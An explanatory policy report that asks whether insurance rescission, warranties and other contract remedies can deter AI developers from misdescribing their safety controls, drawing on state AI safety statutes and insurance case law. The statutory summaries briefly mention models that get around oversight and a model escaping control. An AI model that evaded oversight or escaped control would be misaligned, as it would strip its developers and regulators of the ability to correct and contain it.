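# Can contract remedies keep AI developers truthful about their safety controls?

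## What do AI developers state about their safety controls, and what happens if it is untrue?

Companies that train the most capable AI models describe, in public and in private, what they do to keep those models from causing harm. A safety control is any measure a developer says it has in place for this purpose, such as monitoring for misuse or limiting who can access a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). An attestation is a firm's formal statement, usually signed, that a control exists or that the firm follows a certain practice. Insurers, customers and governments act on such statements but can rarely look inside the company to check whether they are true.

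Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a typical claim about its safety controls in May 2025, when it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It said it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. Weights are very large files, so a thief who had broken in would need a long time to copy them out through a narrow connection, and the security team would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic's engineers can check the claim by looking at the network configuration. An outside auditor could check it if Anthropic let one in, and a government investigator could demand the records. Everyone else, including customers who use Claude over the internet, has to rely on the company's word, because the model's answers do not reveal how Anthropic runs its servers.

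### The documents and their readers

Developers began publishing descriptions of their safety controls voluntarily. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The act made the practice a legal duty, and New York and Illinois have since passed acts that copy much of its text. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), lists transparency reports, system or model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports as the usual products of these laws. Developers also describe their controls in commercial documents that no AI statute governs.

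| Document | What the developer describes in it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) | Which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which controls it will apply, how it secures unreleased weights | Anyone, on the developer's website |
| System card, model card or transparency report | One model's intended uses, the results of its risk assessments, the part outside evaluators played | Anyone, by the day of release |
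| Summary of risks from internal use | Dangers from models that the company runs for its own purposes, including models that get around oversight | State officials, normally every three months |
| Incident report | What went wrong, and when | State officials, within 15 days in California and 72 hours under the New York and Illinois acts |
| Marketing material and privacy policies | How safe the product is and how the company handles data | Customers |
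| Insurance applications and customer contracts | Answers to the other side's questions about particular controls | The insurer or the customer |

The documents that go to state officials are exempt from public-records requests, and the public ones may be redacted. SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes the nature of each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. A developer would likely redact a detailed account of how it guards its model weights, since the account would also help a thief. Developers therefore often have good reason to be vague about the controls that outsiders would most like to test.

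### The statutes against false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law also prohibits large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, from making such a statement about whether they have implemented their framework or comply with it.

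Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The first prohibition would therefore usually not cover a false claim about how well a chatbot protects teenagers, but both prohibitions would probably cover a false claim about limiting data flow from the servers that hold the weights, because a large developer's framework has to address the security of unreleased weights.

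Both prohibitions exempt a statement made in good faith if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes that the company's misuse monitoring is running, but has never asked anyone, is acting in good faith but may lack reasonable grounds. If the executive asked the right engineers and got a wrong answer, the statement probably meets both conditions, and the company then escapes a penalty even though the public was misinformed.

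Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for them if they do. A large developer is also liable if it fails to follow its own framework, even if it has said nothing untrue about it. However, the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

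New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's two prohibitions and the good-faith exception almost word for word. As in California, the Attorney General brings the case, and only against large developers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act states that it creates no private right of action, so a customer or an injured person cannot sue under it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's insurance regulator, administers the act.

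An Attorney General still has to find out that a statement is false, and employees are one source of that information. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

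Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. It contains the same prohibitions and exception, with New York's scale of penalties. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). The audit covers the ban on false statements as well as the framework, because both are in the same section of the act.

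Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the audit fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, take no notes and remove nothing. The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", including any material deviations and a detailed assessment of internal controls.

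Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state agency that administers the act. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The officials who might bring a case will therefore know much less than the auditor, and how much they learn will depend partly on what the developer redacts. An audit this thorough also costs money, which matters once an insurer or a customer has to pay for one.

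### How large the fines are

For the smallest company subject to the penalties, with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue. A $3 million fine is a little over two days of revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. The property damage in the definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for a first violation.

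These figures are the maximum for each violation, and the penalty clauses do not specify how to count violations. If a developer repeats a false sentence in five system cards, that might be one violation or five. A court that counted more violations could impose a larger total penalty, although it would take hundreds of violations to make a financial difference to a company of the larger size.

Legislators chose the low figures deliberately. Amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's amendment cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, Morrison Foerster reports. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff make a reasonable case that California was right to concentrate on transparency. Mandatory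 reports provide data on incidents and safeguards that governments and insurers now lack, so on this view the laws are useful even if the fines are small. But the data will be unreliable if developers misreport, and a developer may decide that an embarrassing admission would hurt it more than a possible $1 million fine.

### Enforcement so far

No one has yet had occasion to enforce the RAISE Act, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. The most prominent official inquiry into what developers do and say about safety is by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It rests on the FTC's much older power to investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive, such as misleading users.

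On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. By mid-October, the FTC had sent both companies civil subpoenas for documents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI responded that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

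The demands to each company run to 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies, so the FTC will be able to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

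That was still the latest public news of the inquiry in early December 2026. The agency was gathering evidence, and the reports mention no finding that either company deceived anyone. The inquiry shows how much work it takes a government to establish whether a particular statement was true: subpoenas, dozens of pages of requests and sworn witnesses.

### What a contract can add

A fine under the state acts goes to the state. It does not compensate an insurer that set its price based on a false answer, or a customer who chose a developer for its security. These parties can still use any rights they have elsewhere, because the duties in all three acts are cumulative and the acts preserve existing remedies. The most promising of those rights come from contracts.

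A premium is the price a customer pays for an insurance policy, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay out under it. Before issuing a policy, the insurer usually asks for an application, which is a form with attached documents in which the firm answers questions about itself. Schwarcz and Wolff describe long questionnaires as the industry standard in cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. They add that these questionnaires often miss how a firm has configured a safeguard such as encryption. First-party cover pays for the insured firm's own losses, such as the cost of restoring its systems after an attack. Liability cover pays what the firm owes to others, such as a court award to someone its product injured.

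If one party to a contract has misled the other, the law offers three basic remedies. Damages compensate the misled party with money for the loss the falsehood caused. Termination ends the contract from that point on but doesn't undo what has already happened under it. Rescission, which insurers also call voiding the policy, undoes the contract from its start, so an insurer returns the premium and owes nothing, even on a claim the firm has already made.

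A hypothetical example shows how much these remedies differ. Suppose a developer pays a $2 million premium for liability cover with a limit of $100 million, and its application describes a safety control that does not exist. It then owes $60 million to the victims of an accident. If the insurer's remedy is damages, it pays the claim and recovers perhaps $1 million, the extra premium it would have charged had it known the truth. If it terminates the policy, it still pays the $60 million, but the developer must find new cover for the following year. If it rescinds the policy, it returns the $2 million premium and pays nothing towards the accident. Rescission therefore costs the developer $58 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation of any of the three state acts.

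An insurer can seek rescission without an Attorney General taking an interest, and the sum at stake grows with the loss. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind a cyber policy over a firm's answers about its login security (*Travelers v. International Control Services*). But rescission may leave the victims in the example unpaid if the developer cannot pay the $60 million itself. The insurer also has to show that the answer was false, which is easier for some statements about safety than for others. Customers and governments have contracts with developers too, and could end them or claim compensation.

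This report tests the proposal that AI developers who misdescribe their safety controls should lose a contractual benefit they value, whether insurance cover, a customer's business or a government contract.

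## When can an insurer void a policy because of a false statement?

An insurer in the United States can usually void a policy if it proves that the applicant made a false statement and that the statement was material, meaning that the truth would have changed the insurer's decision to provide cover or the terms it offered. The insurer may also have to show that it relied on the statement. Some laws require proof that the applicant meant to deceive, but in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with AI safety acts, an honest mistake can be enough to void most kinds of business policy.

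### Where the rule comes from

The rule goes back to *Carter v Boehm*, which the Court of King's Bench in London decided in 1766. George Carter was the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British trading post on Sumatra. His brother bought insurance for him against the fort's capture by a European enemy, and Charles Boehm underwrote the policy, taking on the risk in return for a premium. The French captured the fort, and Boehm refused to pay because Carter had not told him how weak the fort was or how likely an attack was.

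Lord Mansfield, the presiding judge, reasoned that the facts an insurer needs to calculate a risk lie "most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only". The insurer trusts the applicant to disclose those facts, so withholding them voids the policy. Mansfield applied this rule even where "the suppression should happen through mistake, without any fraudulent intention" (quoted by the legal research company Alexi), because a mistake misleads the insurer just as much. The historian Robin Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm*, credits the decision with setting the standard of utmost good faith for disclosure in modern insurance. An AI developer's insurer is in much the same position as Boehm, since few outsiders know how the developer guards its model weights.

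A jury of merchants nevertheless found for Carter, and Mansfield let the verdict stand. Mansfield held in *Carter v Boehm* that an applicant may stay silent about what the insurer already knows, ought to know or "waives being informed of". He added that an insurer who does not object to the silence when he signs "cannot take it up now, after the event". Boehm knew that he was insuring a fort whose governor feared an attack. He was told nothing about the fort's condition and signed without asking.

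American law has kept both the duty to be candid and its limits. *Rescission of Insurance Policies*, from the legal publisher vLex, describes California's Insurance Code as a model of Mansfield's rule.

### What the insurer has to prove

To void a policy over a false statement in Illinois, an insurer must first identify a false statement in the policy or the written application, under section 154 of the insurance code (the Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties*). A false claim on a developer's website would therefore not be enough, unless the developer had attached the document containing it to its application.

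New York's Insurance Law section 3105 (*Representations by the insured*, New York State Senate, 2014) covers anything the applicant tells the insurer to persuade it to make the contract, whether or not it is on the form, but only if it is a "statement as to past or present fact". "We restrict access to our model weights" would qualify, but "we will test every new model before release" probably would not, because it is a promise about the future. California's section 359 also covers promises. A promise that the parties write into the policy as an insurance warranty follows separate rules.

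Silence can also be grounds for voiding a policy. In California, failing to communicate what one knows and ought to communicate is concealment. Justia's *Concealment* (2010) gives the text of the duty, which requires each side to share, in good faith, material facts that the other has no means of finding out. In principle, a Californian developer could lose its cover by not disclosing a failed safety control, even if no question on the application form mentioned it. In Illinois, an incomplete answer may be a misrepresentation if it prevents the insurer from assessing the risk properly, as Judge Andrea Wood (2023) noted in *Call One Inc v. Berkley Insurance Company*. She also held that each renewal is a new contract, so an insurer can't void this year's policy because of a lie in an application from three years ago, although it can use the old form as evidence that the new one is false.

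The statement must also be false. Under section 358 of the code, a representation is false in California "when the facts fail to correspond with its assertions or stipulations". If the insurer's question was unclear, New York courts read it in the applicant's favour because insurers write the forms, as Judge Anne Nardacci (2024) explained in *Integris Risk Retention Group v. Capital Region Orthopaedics Associates*. Suppose an insurer asks a developer, "Do you monitor for misuse?", and the developer monitors its consumer chatbot but not the version it sells to businesses. A "yes" is arguably true, so the insurer would have trouble voiding the policy over it.

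Materiality usually takes more argument. In New York, a misrepresentation is material only if knowledge of the facts "would have led to a refusal by the insurer to make such contract". The word "such" helps insurers, because an insurer that would have sold the same cover at a higher price can argue that it would have refused the contract at the price it charged. The statute also lets a court hear how the insurer has treated similar applicants, so an insurer that regularly covers firms without a particular control will struggle to show that the control mattered.

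The Illinois test is whether the false statement "materially affects either the acceptance of the risk or the hazard assumed". Courts ask how a reasonably careful and intelligent person would have seen the facts, though some courts are stricter than others. In *Direct Auto v. Koziol*, a driver applying for car insurance had left out a Ford that was insured separately, and the insurer showed that it would have charged 35 per cent more had it known. The Illinois Appellate Court found that the higher price alone did not prove materiality, because the insurer had no evidence that its risk had actually increased, according to the law firm Traub Lieberman.

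Some states, but not all, require the false statement to be connected to the loss. Under one part of Arkansas's statute, the insurer must show a causal relationship between the misrepresentation and the hazard that led to the loss, according to Cozen O'Connor's *state by state rescission standards select jurisdictions*. Without such a rule, an insurer could use a developer's false answer about how it guards its model weights to avoid paying for an accident unrelated to theft.

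Reliance means that the insurer acted on the statement, so an insurer that already knew the truth was not misled by the form. In California, Justice Mosk (2005), in *Mitchell v. United National Insurance*, upheld the rescission of a fire policy partly because nobody disputed that the insurer had relied on the misstatements. New York's section 3105 does not list reliance separately, but an insurer that wants damages for fraud, and not just to void the policy, must prove more. In *Ambac v. Countrywide*, which Meyer Suozzi (2017) discusses, a New York appeals court required such an insurer to prove that its reliance was justified.

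Intent to deceive is the element that insurers most often don't have to prove. The Illinois statute applies to a statement that is either material or "made with actual intent to deceive". A federal appeals court applied this rule when it upheld Pacific Life's decision to void a life policy over an undisclosed cancer diagnosis. The court noted that a misrepresentation can void a policy "even if innocently made" (opinion on FindLaw). New York requires intent only for certain kinds of health insurance. Under California's section 331, "Concealment, whether intentional or unintentional, entitles the injured party to rescind insurance." Section 359 gives the same right if a representation is "false in a material point", and Justice Mosk held that a negligent or unintentional error is enough under both sections.

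### A successful rescission

*Call One v. Berkley* shows how an insurer can win without proving that anyone lied. Call One, a telecommunications company in Illinois, had bought professional liability insurance, which covers claims about a firm's work, from Berkley and its affiliate since 2011. According to Berkley, Call One failed for ten years to collect and pass on taxes that its customers owed. The City of Chicago began auditing Call One in 2016, and each year from 2016 through 2018, Call One signed a form that gave the city more time to bring a claim.

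In June 2018, Call One applied to renew its policy. One question on the form was whether the claims, losses or circumstances it had reported in earlier applications had changed in the past 12 months. Call One left the box blank. In 2011 it had told its insurer that it knew of no circumstances likely to lead to a claim, and in 2015 and 2017 it had answered that nothing had changed.

The Illinois Attorney General subpoenaed Call One in 2019. Call One settled with the state for $2.5 million and sued Berkley for refusing to cover the settlement (Setty, 2025, *Court OKs Policy Rescission In $2.5M Tax Coverage Row*). Berkley said it discovered the misstatements only because Call One's former executive chairman filed a complaint in December 2020 describing misconduct by the company's officers. Berkley then asked the court to rescind the policy.

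The court ruled for Berkley on 30 September 2025, without a trial, holding that Call One had made a misrepresentation by failing to disclose the audit. Call One argued that it had never admitted any wrongdoing, but the court answered that the audit itself rested on an allegation of underpaid tax. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations In Renewal* (2025) reports that the court found the testimony of Berkley's underwriter insufficient to prove that the audit was material. He testified that he had relied on the application when he offered terms, but not that he would have rejected it or charged more. The court found the audit material anyway, because a reasonable person who knew about it would "at the very least, reconsider" the premium.

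That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Koziol*, where proof of a much higher premium was not enough. One difference is that an audit for unpaid tax obviously makes a claim more likely, while a second car with its own insurance may not. Still, an applicant in Illinois can't easily predict which omissions a court will treat as material.

The audit had not caused the state's lawsuit, but this did not affect the result. The court added that Berkley would otherwise have had to treat the lawsuit as a covered claim, so Call One had to pay for the settlement itself because it had not disclosed the audit. Berkley was fortunate to have signed forms showing that the audit existed and a senior insider who had fallen out with Call One. An insurer that suspects an AI developer of misdescribing its safety controls may have no such documents or insider.

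### Whose knowledge counts when one officer signs

Berkley also had little trouble showing what Call One knew. Wiley's *Renewal Omission Proves Costly* explains that the company's chief financial officer had signed one of the city's forms less than a year before signing the renewal application. In a large company, the person who signs will often know much less. For example, an AI developer's chief financial officer might sign an application stating that the company monitors all its models for misuse, while an engineer knows that monitoring of one model stopped a month ago.

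Under the ordinary rule in all three states, the insurer can rescind the policy if the false answer was material, even though the finance chief did not know it was false. In California, applicants who explain that they are passing on information from someone else are not responsible for its truth, unless it came from their own agent, whose duty it was to provide it. The engineer in charge of monitoring would probably be such an agent, so the company would still be responsible for information the engineer provided.

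Many forms have the signer declare that the answers are true to the best of their "knowledge and belief", which can make the policy harder to void. In Illinois, an insurer that chooses this wording has to prove that the applicant knew or believed the answer was false, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. The article, which discusses Travelers' suit over a firm's login security, relies on *Golden Rule v. Schwartz*, a 2003 decision of the state's Supreme Court. With that wording, the finance chief in the example would have a good defence, much like the good-faith exception in the state AI acts. An insurer that wants the stricter rule can leave the phrase out.

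One person's false answer can also void other people's coverage. In *Illinois State Bar Association Mutual v. Tuzzolino & Terpinas* (2015), the Illinois Supreme Court let an insurer void a small law firm's whole policy because one partner had lied on the renewal form, even though the other partner didn't know about the lie.

Under the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015, a company is treated as knowing only what its senior managers and the people responsible for its insurance know. However, it also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *The Insurance Act 2015*. A developer would probably fail this test if it never asked the engineer who runs its monitoring, but it would have a better case if it asked and got a wrong answer.

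### What voiding does, and how insurers lose the right

Rescission undoes the whole policy. The insured firm gets its premium back but loses cover for every claim, including those unrelated to the false answer, unless a law protecting injured third parties limits the remedy. In California, rescission voids the policy from its start whether or not the misstatement was intentional, according to a federal court opinion on FindLaw. The text of section 359 differs slightly, allowing rescission "from the time the representation becomes false". This could matter if a developer kept a promise for six months and then broke it.

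Rescission is risky for the insurer too. Courts treat it as an equitable remedy, so a party seeking it must also act fairly. vLex warns that an insurer that rescinds on weak evidence may itself be sued.

An insurer can lose the right to void a policy by ignoring an obvious gap in the application, as happened in *Integris*. Capital Region Orthopaedics, a medical practice in Albany, New York, and two of its doctors applied for malpractice insurance in September 2022. A few months earlier, one of their patients had become paralysed after back surgery. Each of the three application forms had 13 questions about claims and complaints, with an instruction to attach a separate explanation for any "yes".

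The applicants answered "yes" to 34 of the 39 questions. The practice disclosed 44 malpractice claims or suits, and all three applicants reported serious outcomes such as death and paralysis. Neither doctor attached an explanation, and the practice wrote only seven sentences, mostly about the quality of its care. Integris issued the policies anyway. In August 2023, after the patient and his wife had sued, Integris asked the court to rescind the policies because the forms had omitted the patient's injury.

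Judge Nardacci dismissed the claim. She applied a rule that the US Supreme Court had used in 1887, that an insurer gives up the right to object to an omission if an answer is visibly missing or incomplete and it issues the policy without asking further. Integris could have asked for the explanations its form required, but it did not allege that it had. The decision settled only whether Integris had to pay for the applicants' legal defence. Whether it had to pay any damages depended on the malpractice case, which was still undecided.

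This kind of waiver applies to gaps, and would not have helped an applicant who wrote a clear but false "no". It gives an insurer a reason to read the form closely, but not to test whether complete answers are true. The outcome contrasts with *Call One*, where a blank box helped the insurer. The two courts applied the laws of different states, and Integris had 34 "yes" answers showing that something was missing.

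Judge Nardacci's second reason was that Integris had kept the premiums. In New York, an insurer that accepts premiums after learning of grounds for rescission generally can't rescind. Integris learned of the injury in April 2023. The policies cost more than $500,000, payable in quarterly instalments, and nothing in its complaint suggested that it had refused or returned any of the money. It had written to the applicants to reserve its rights and had offered a refund if it succeeded in rescinding, but the judge held that it could not keep the money while seeking to rescind the policies.

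An insurer can also lose its case by waiting too long. In *Call One*, four years passed between the renewal application and Berkley's request for rescission, but the court excused the delay because Berkley had acted promptly once it knew of the false statement. A New York federal judge, however, ruled for a debris removal company because the insurer had missed the legal deadline for its misrepresentation claims, according to Mealey's *Judgment Granted For Debris Removal Company In Insurance Policy Rescission Suit* (2026). For some kinds of policy, Illinois bars rescission after one year or one policy term, whichever is shorter.

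### Scaling the remedy to the fault

American courts generally either uphold the whole policy or let the insurer rescind it. If the misstatement was material and the insurer kept its right to rescind, an applicant who made an honest mistake loses as much cover as one who lied. In August 2016, the UK's Insurance Act 2015 replaced this all-or-nothing approach for business insurance. A business must now make a "fair presentation" of the risk to its insurer. If it doesn't, the remedy depends on whether the failure was deliberate or reckless and, if it was neither, on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth.

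Schedule 1 of the act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, gives a formula for cases where the insurer would have charged a higher premium. The insurer pays a share of the claim equal to the premium it charged divided by the premium it would have charged. In an example from the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015), an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 may cut its payment by a third.

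The same method applies to the earlier example of a developer that paid a $2 million premium, described a safety control that did not exist and then owed $60 million to accident victims. The table assumes that the premium would have been $3 million if the developer had told the truth.

| The developer's fault | What the insurer would have done had it known | What happens to the $60 million claim |
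|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Irrelevant | The insurer pays nothing and keeps the $2 million premium |
| Neither | Refused to insure the developer | The insurer pays nothing and returns the premium |
| Neither | Excluded this kind of accident | The insurer pays nothing for this accident, but the policy stays in force |
| Neither | Charged $3 million | The insurer pays two thirds, or $40 million |

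An insurer may combine the last two remedies. If it would have excluded theft of model weights and also charged a higher premium, it can refuse a claim for such theft and pay only part of any other claim.

In the last row, a careless mistake costs the developer $20 million, which is far more than the $1 million of extra premium it should have paid but much less than the $58 million it would lose under rescission. *Proportionate reduction remedies in EL/PL claims*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives more ordinary examples, such as a business that forgets to mention its earlier claims or a director's previous insolvent company. In those cases, an insurer can often use its prices for similar businesses to work out what it would have charged if it had known the truth. Insurers have far fewer comparable policies for frontier AI developers, so the two sides could argue for a long time about what the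 premium would have been.

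## How does a warranty differ from a representation?

A representation is a statement of fact that helps persuade an insurer to sell a policy. It only has to be true in substance, and only up to the time the parties make the contract. An insurance warranty is a term of the policy in which the insured firm promises that a fact is true or will stay true. Traditionally, the firm had to keep that promise exactly. If it didn't, the insurer owed nothing, even for a loss unrelated to the broken promise. New York and the United Kingdom have softened this rule by statute, but insurers can restore much of its strictness by wording the policy carefully.

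The difference matters for AI developers because their safety controls change often. A developer that truthfully tells its insurer in January that it monitors all its models for misuse has made a true representation, even if it switches the monitoring off in March. If it had instead warranted that it would monitor them all year, it would be in breach from March.

### Lord Mansfield's two ships

Lord Mansfield, the judge in *Carter v Boehm*, also distinguished representations from warranties in *Pawson v Watson* (1778). The written instructions for insuring a ship stated that it carried 12 guns and 20 men. It sailed with fewer than 20 men, but boys made up the number, and it was no easier to capture than the instructions suggested. Mansfield held that the instructions were only a representation because they were not part of the written policy. They were true in substance, so the insurers had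 to pay.

*De Hahn v Hartley* (1786) had the opposite outcome. The insurance policy contained a warranty that a ship would sail from Liverpool with 50 hands. Crew size mattered to insurers because a large crew could fight off pirates, as the English Court of Appeal explained in *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025). The ship left with 46 hands, took on six more in Anglesey, and had more than 50 when she was lost. The shortfall could hardly have caused the loss, but the court in *De Hahn* held that the insurer's liability had ended when the ship left Liverpool.

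Mansfield thought it "perfectly immaterial for what purpose a warranty is introduced". Once a warranty was in the policy, the contract depended on literal compliance with it. Justice Yeates of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania repeated Mansfield's words in 1810 and contrasted a warranty with a representation, which "may be equitably and substantially answered". The strict rule makes outcomes more certain, since a court does not have to estimate how much difference four sailors made, but it is very hard on firms that nearly comply. If a developer warranted that it would test every model before release, and tested 39 of its 40 models, missing only a minor update, it would have broken the warranty just as if it had tested none.

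### How every answer became a warranty

Insurers applied this rule to the whole application by adding a sentence stating that the applicant's answers formed the "basis of the contract", which turned each answer into a warranty. An insurer could then escape liability if any answer was wrong, without having to show that the answer was material.

In *Dawsons, Limited v Bonnin and Others* (1922), a Glasgow firm had insured a lorry against fire. Its proposal form gave the wrong address for the lorry's garage. The mistake was innocent and did not make a fire more likely, but a clause in the policy made the form the basis of the contract, so the House of Lords held that the insurers did not have to pay. On a long questionnaire about an AI developer's security, a clause like this would give the insurer dozens of chances to find a harmless error after a loss.

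The UK's law reform bodies recommended changing the strict rules in 1980 and again in 2014. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, the rules had developed when the insured knew much about the risk and the insurer very little, which was increasingly untrue by the late twentieth century. That argument is weaker for AI developers, whose insurers still know little about the risk. But the reformers also thought it unfair for a firm to lose its cover over something irrelevant, and that objection applies equally to AI developers.

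### What the statutes changed

New York's Insurance Law section 3106 (New York State Senate, *Warranty defined; effect of breach*, 2014) treats a policy term as a warranty if the insurer's liability depends on a fact that tends to make a loss less likely, whatever the policy calls the term. A breach defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury within the coverage". If the policy specifies distinct kinds of loss, the insurer can refuse only claims for the kind that the warranty relates to and that the breach made materially more likely. The section does not apply to marine insurance, so the strict rule may survive there.

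New York's test concerns the risk, and the insurer does not have to prove that the breach caused the loss, so security warranties can still be demanding. Triple Diamond Café's policy required that its fire and burglar alarms "will be fully operational throughout the period of the policy". The Commercial Division Blog (2015) reports that the café had not set the alarm, and that a New York appeals court upheld a ruling that it had lost its cover. An AI developer that had installed a monitoring system but not switched it on would be in much the same position.

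The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* made three changes for business insurance:

- Section 9 stops insurers from converting an applicant's representations into warranties, whether by a "basis of the contract" clause or in any other way.
- Section 10 suspends cover while the insured is in breach of a warranty, and restores it once the insured has put the breach right. Before the act, a breach ended the insurer's liability for good.
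- Section 11 applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach if the insured shows that it "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred".

The act still requires exact compliance with a warranty, but it changes the penalty for falling short. Under the new law, the owner in *De Hahn* would have had no cover between Liverpool and Anglesey but would have regained it when the extra hands came aboard. Section 10 treats a missed deadline as put right if the risk later becomes essentially what the parties first had in mind. A developer that warranted it would test a model before release but tested it a month late could probably regain its cover the same way.

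Section 11 gives the insured only limited protection. The insured has to prove that its breach had no connection to the loss, and the government's notes to the act suggest that the insurer can rely on the breach if it even potentially affected the risk. If a developer's misuse monitoring was off when a criminal used its model to plan an attack, the developer would have to show that monitoring could not have reduced the risk, which would be very difficult. The section also excludes any term "defining the risk as a whole", which might include a term that the developer will offer its model only to researchers. Gurses (2018) regards the classification of terms under section 11 as the central issue, because a firm that breaks a term outside the section cannot use this defence.

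### How the court sorted the terms in *Scotbeef*

*Lonham v Scotbeef* was the first appeal to deal with representations and warranties under the act. D&S Storage, which ran refrigerated warehouses, stored meat for the distributor Scotbeef. In October 2019 six pallets of meat were found to be mouldy, and an inspection the following April found another 102 tonnes unfit for people or animals to eat. Scotbeef claimed £395,588 from D&S, which then went into liquidation. Scotbeef therefore pursued D&S's liability insurer, Lonham, as UK law allows.

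D&S had told Lonham that it dealt with its customers on a trade association's standard terms, which limited D&S's liability to £250 per tonne (about £25,600 for the 102 tonnes) and set a nine-month deadline for claims. Lonham had based its premium of only £1,975 on what D&S said about its contracts. But the judge at an earlier trial had found that the standard terms were never part of D&S's contract with Scotbeef, although D&S had mentioned them on its invoices and believed that they applied.

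Lonham's policy contained a clause with several conditions precedent, meaning conditions that had to be met before Lonham had to pay. Three concerned D&S's trading terms. D&S had to declare all its current terms when the policy began. During the policy, it had to trade continuously on the declared terms and take all reasonable steps to include them in its contracts.

The trial judge read these requirements together and treated them all as representations. Nobody had argued that D&S was dishonest or reckless, so Lonham could refuse the whole claim only by proving that it would not have insured D&S on any terms. She found that Lonham had not proved this and ordered it to pay.

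The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in March 2025. It agreed that the declaration was a representation, because it described the facts when the policy began. But it held that the other two requirements had been warranties from the start, because they governed what D&S would do during the policy. Section 9, which stops insurers from converting representations into warranties, therefore did not affect them. D&S had been in breach throughout, so section 10 relieved Lonham of liability for the claim despite D&S's honest belief.

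Section 11 did not help either. The court gave no detailed reason, but a plausible one is that Lonham had insured D&S's liability for the meat, and the missing terms greatly increased that liability even though they did not cause the mould.

Under the judgment, a great deal depends on tense. "We restrict access to our model weights" describes the present, so under the act it is a representation, and an honest mistake may only reduce the insurer's payment. "We will restrict access to our model weights throughout the policy" is a promise about the future. If it appears in the policy as a warranty, the developer can lose the whole claim over an honest mistake. Lonham's barristers, Buckingham and Proctor, welcome the ruling in *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the Insurance Act* as confirmation that insurers can control their risks with suitably worded clauses. They are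 not neutral, since they represented a party to the case, but the result supports their reading.

It is less clear whether a UK insurer can still use a warranty about the present. The Court of Appeal quoted two leading textbooks that differ on this. *Colinvaux's Law of Insurance* describes section 9 as designed to prohibit such warranties, while *Chitty on Contracts* says an insurer can probably still include specific ones, as long as it doesn't turn all the applicant's answers into warranties. The court did not need to choose between them.

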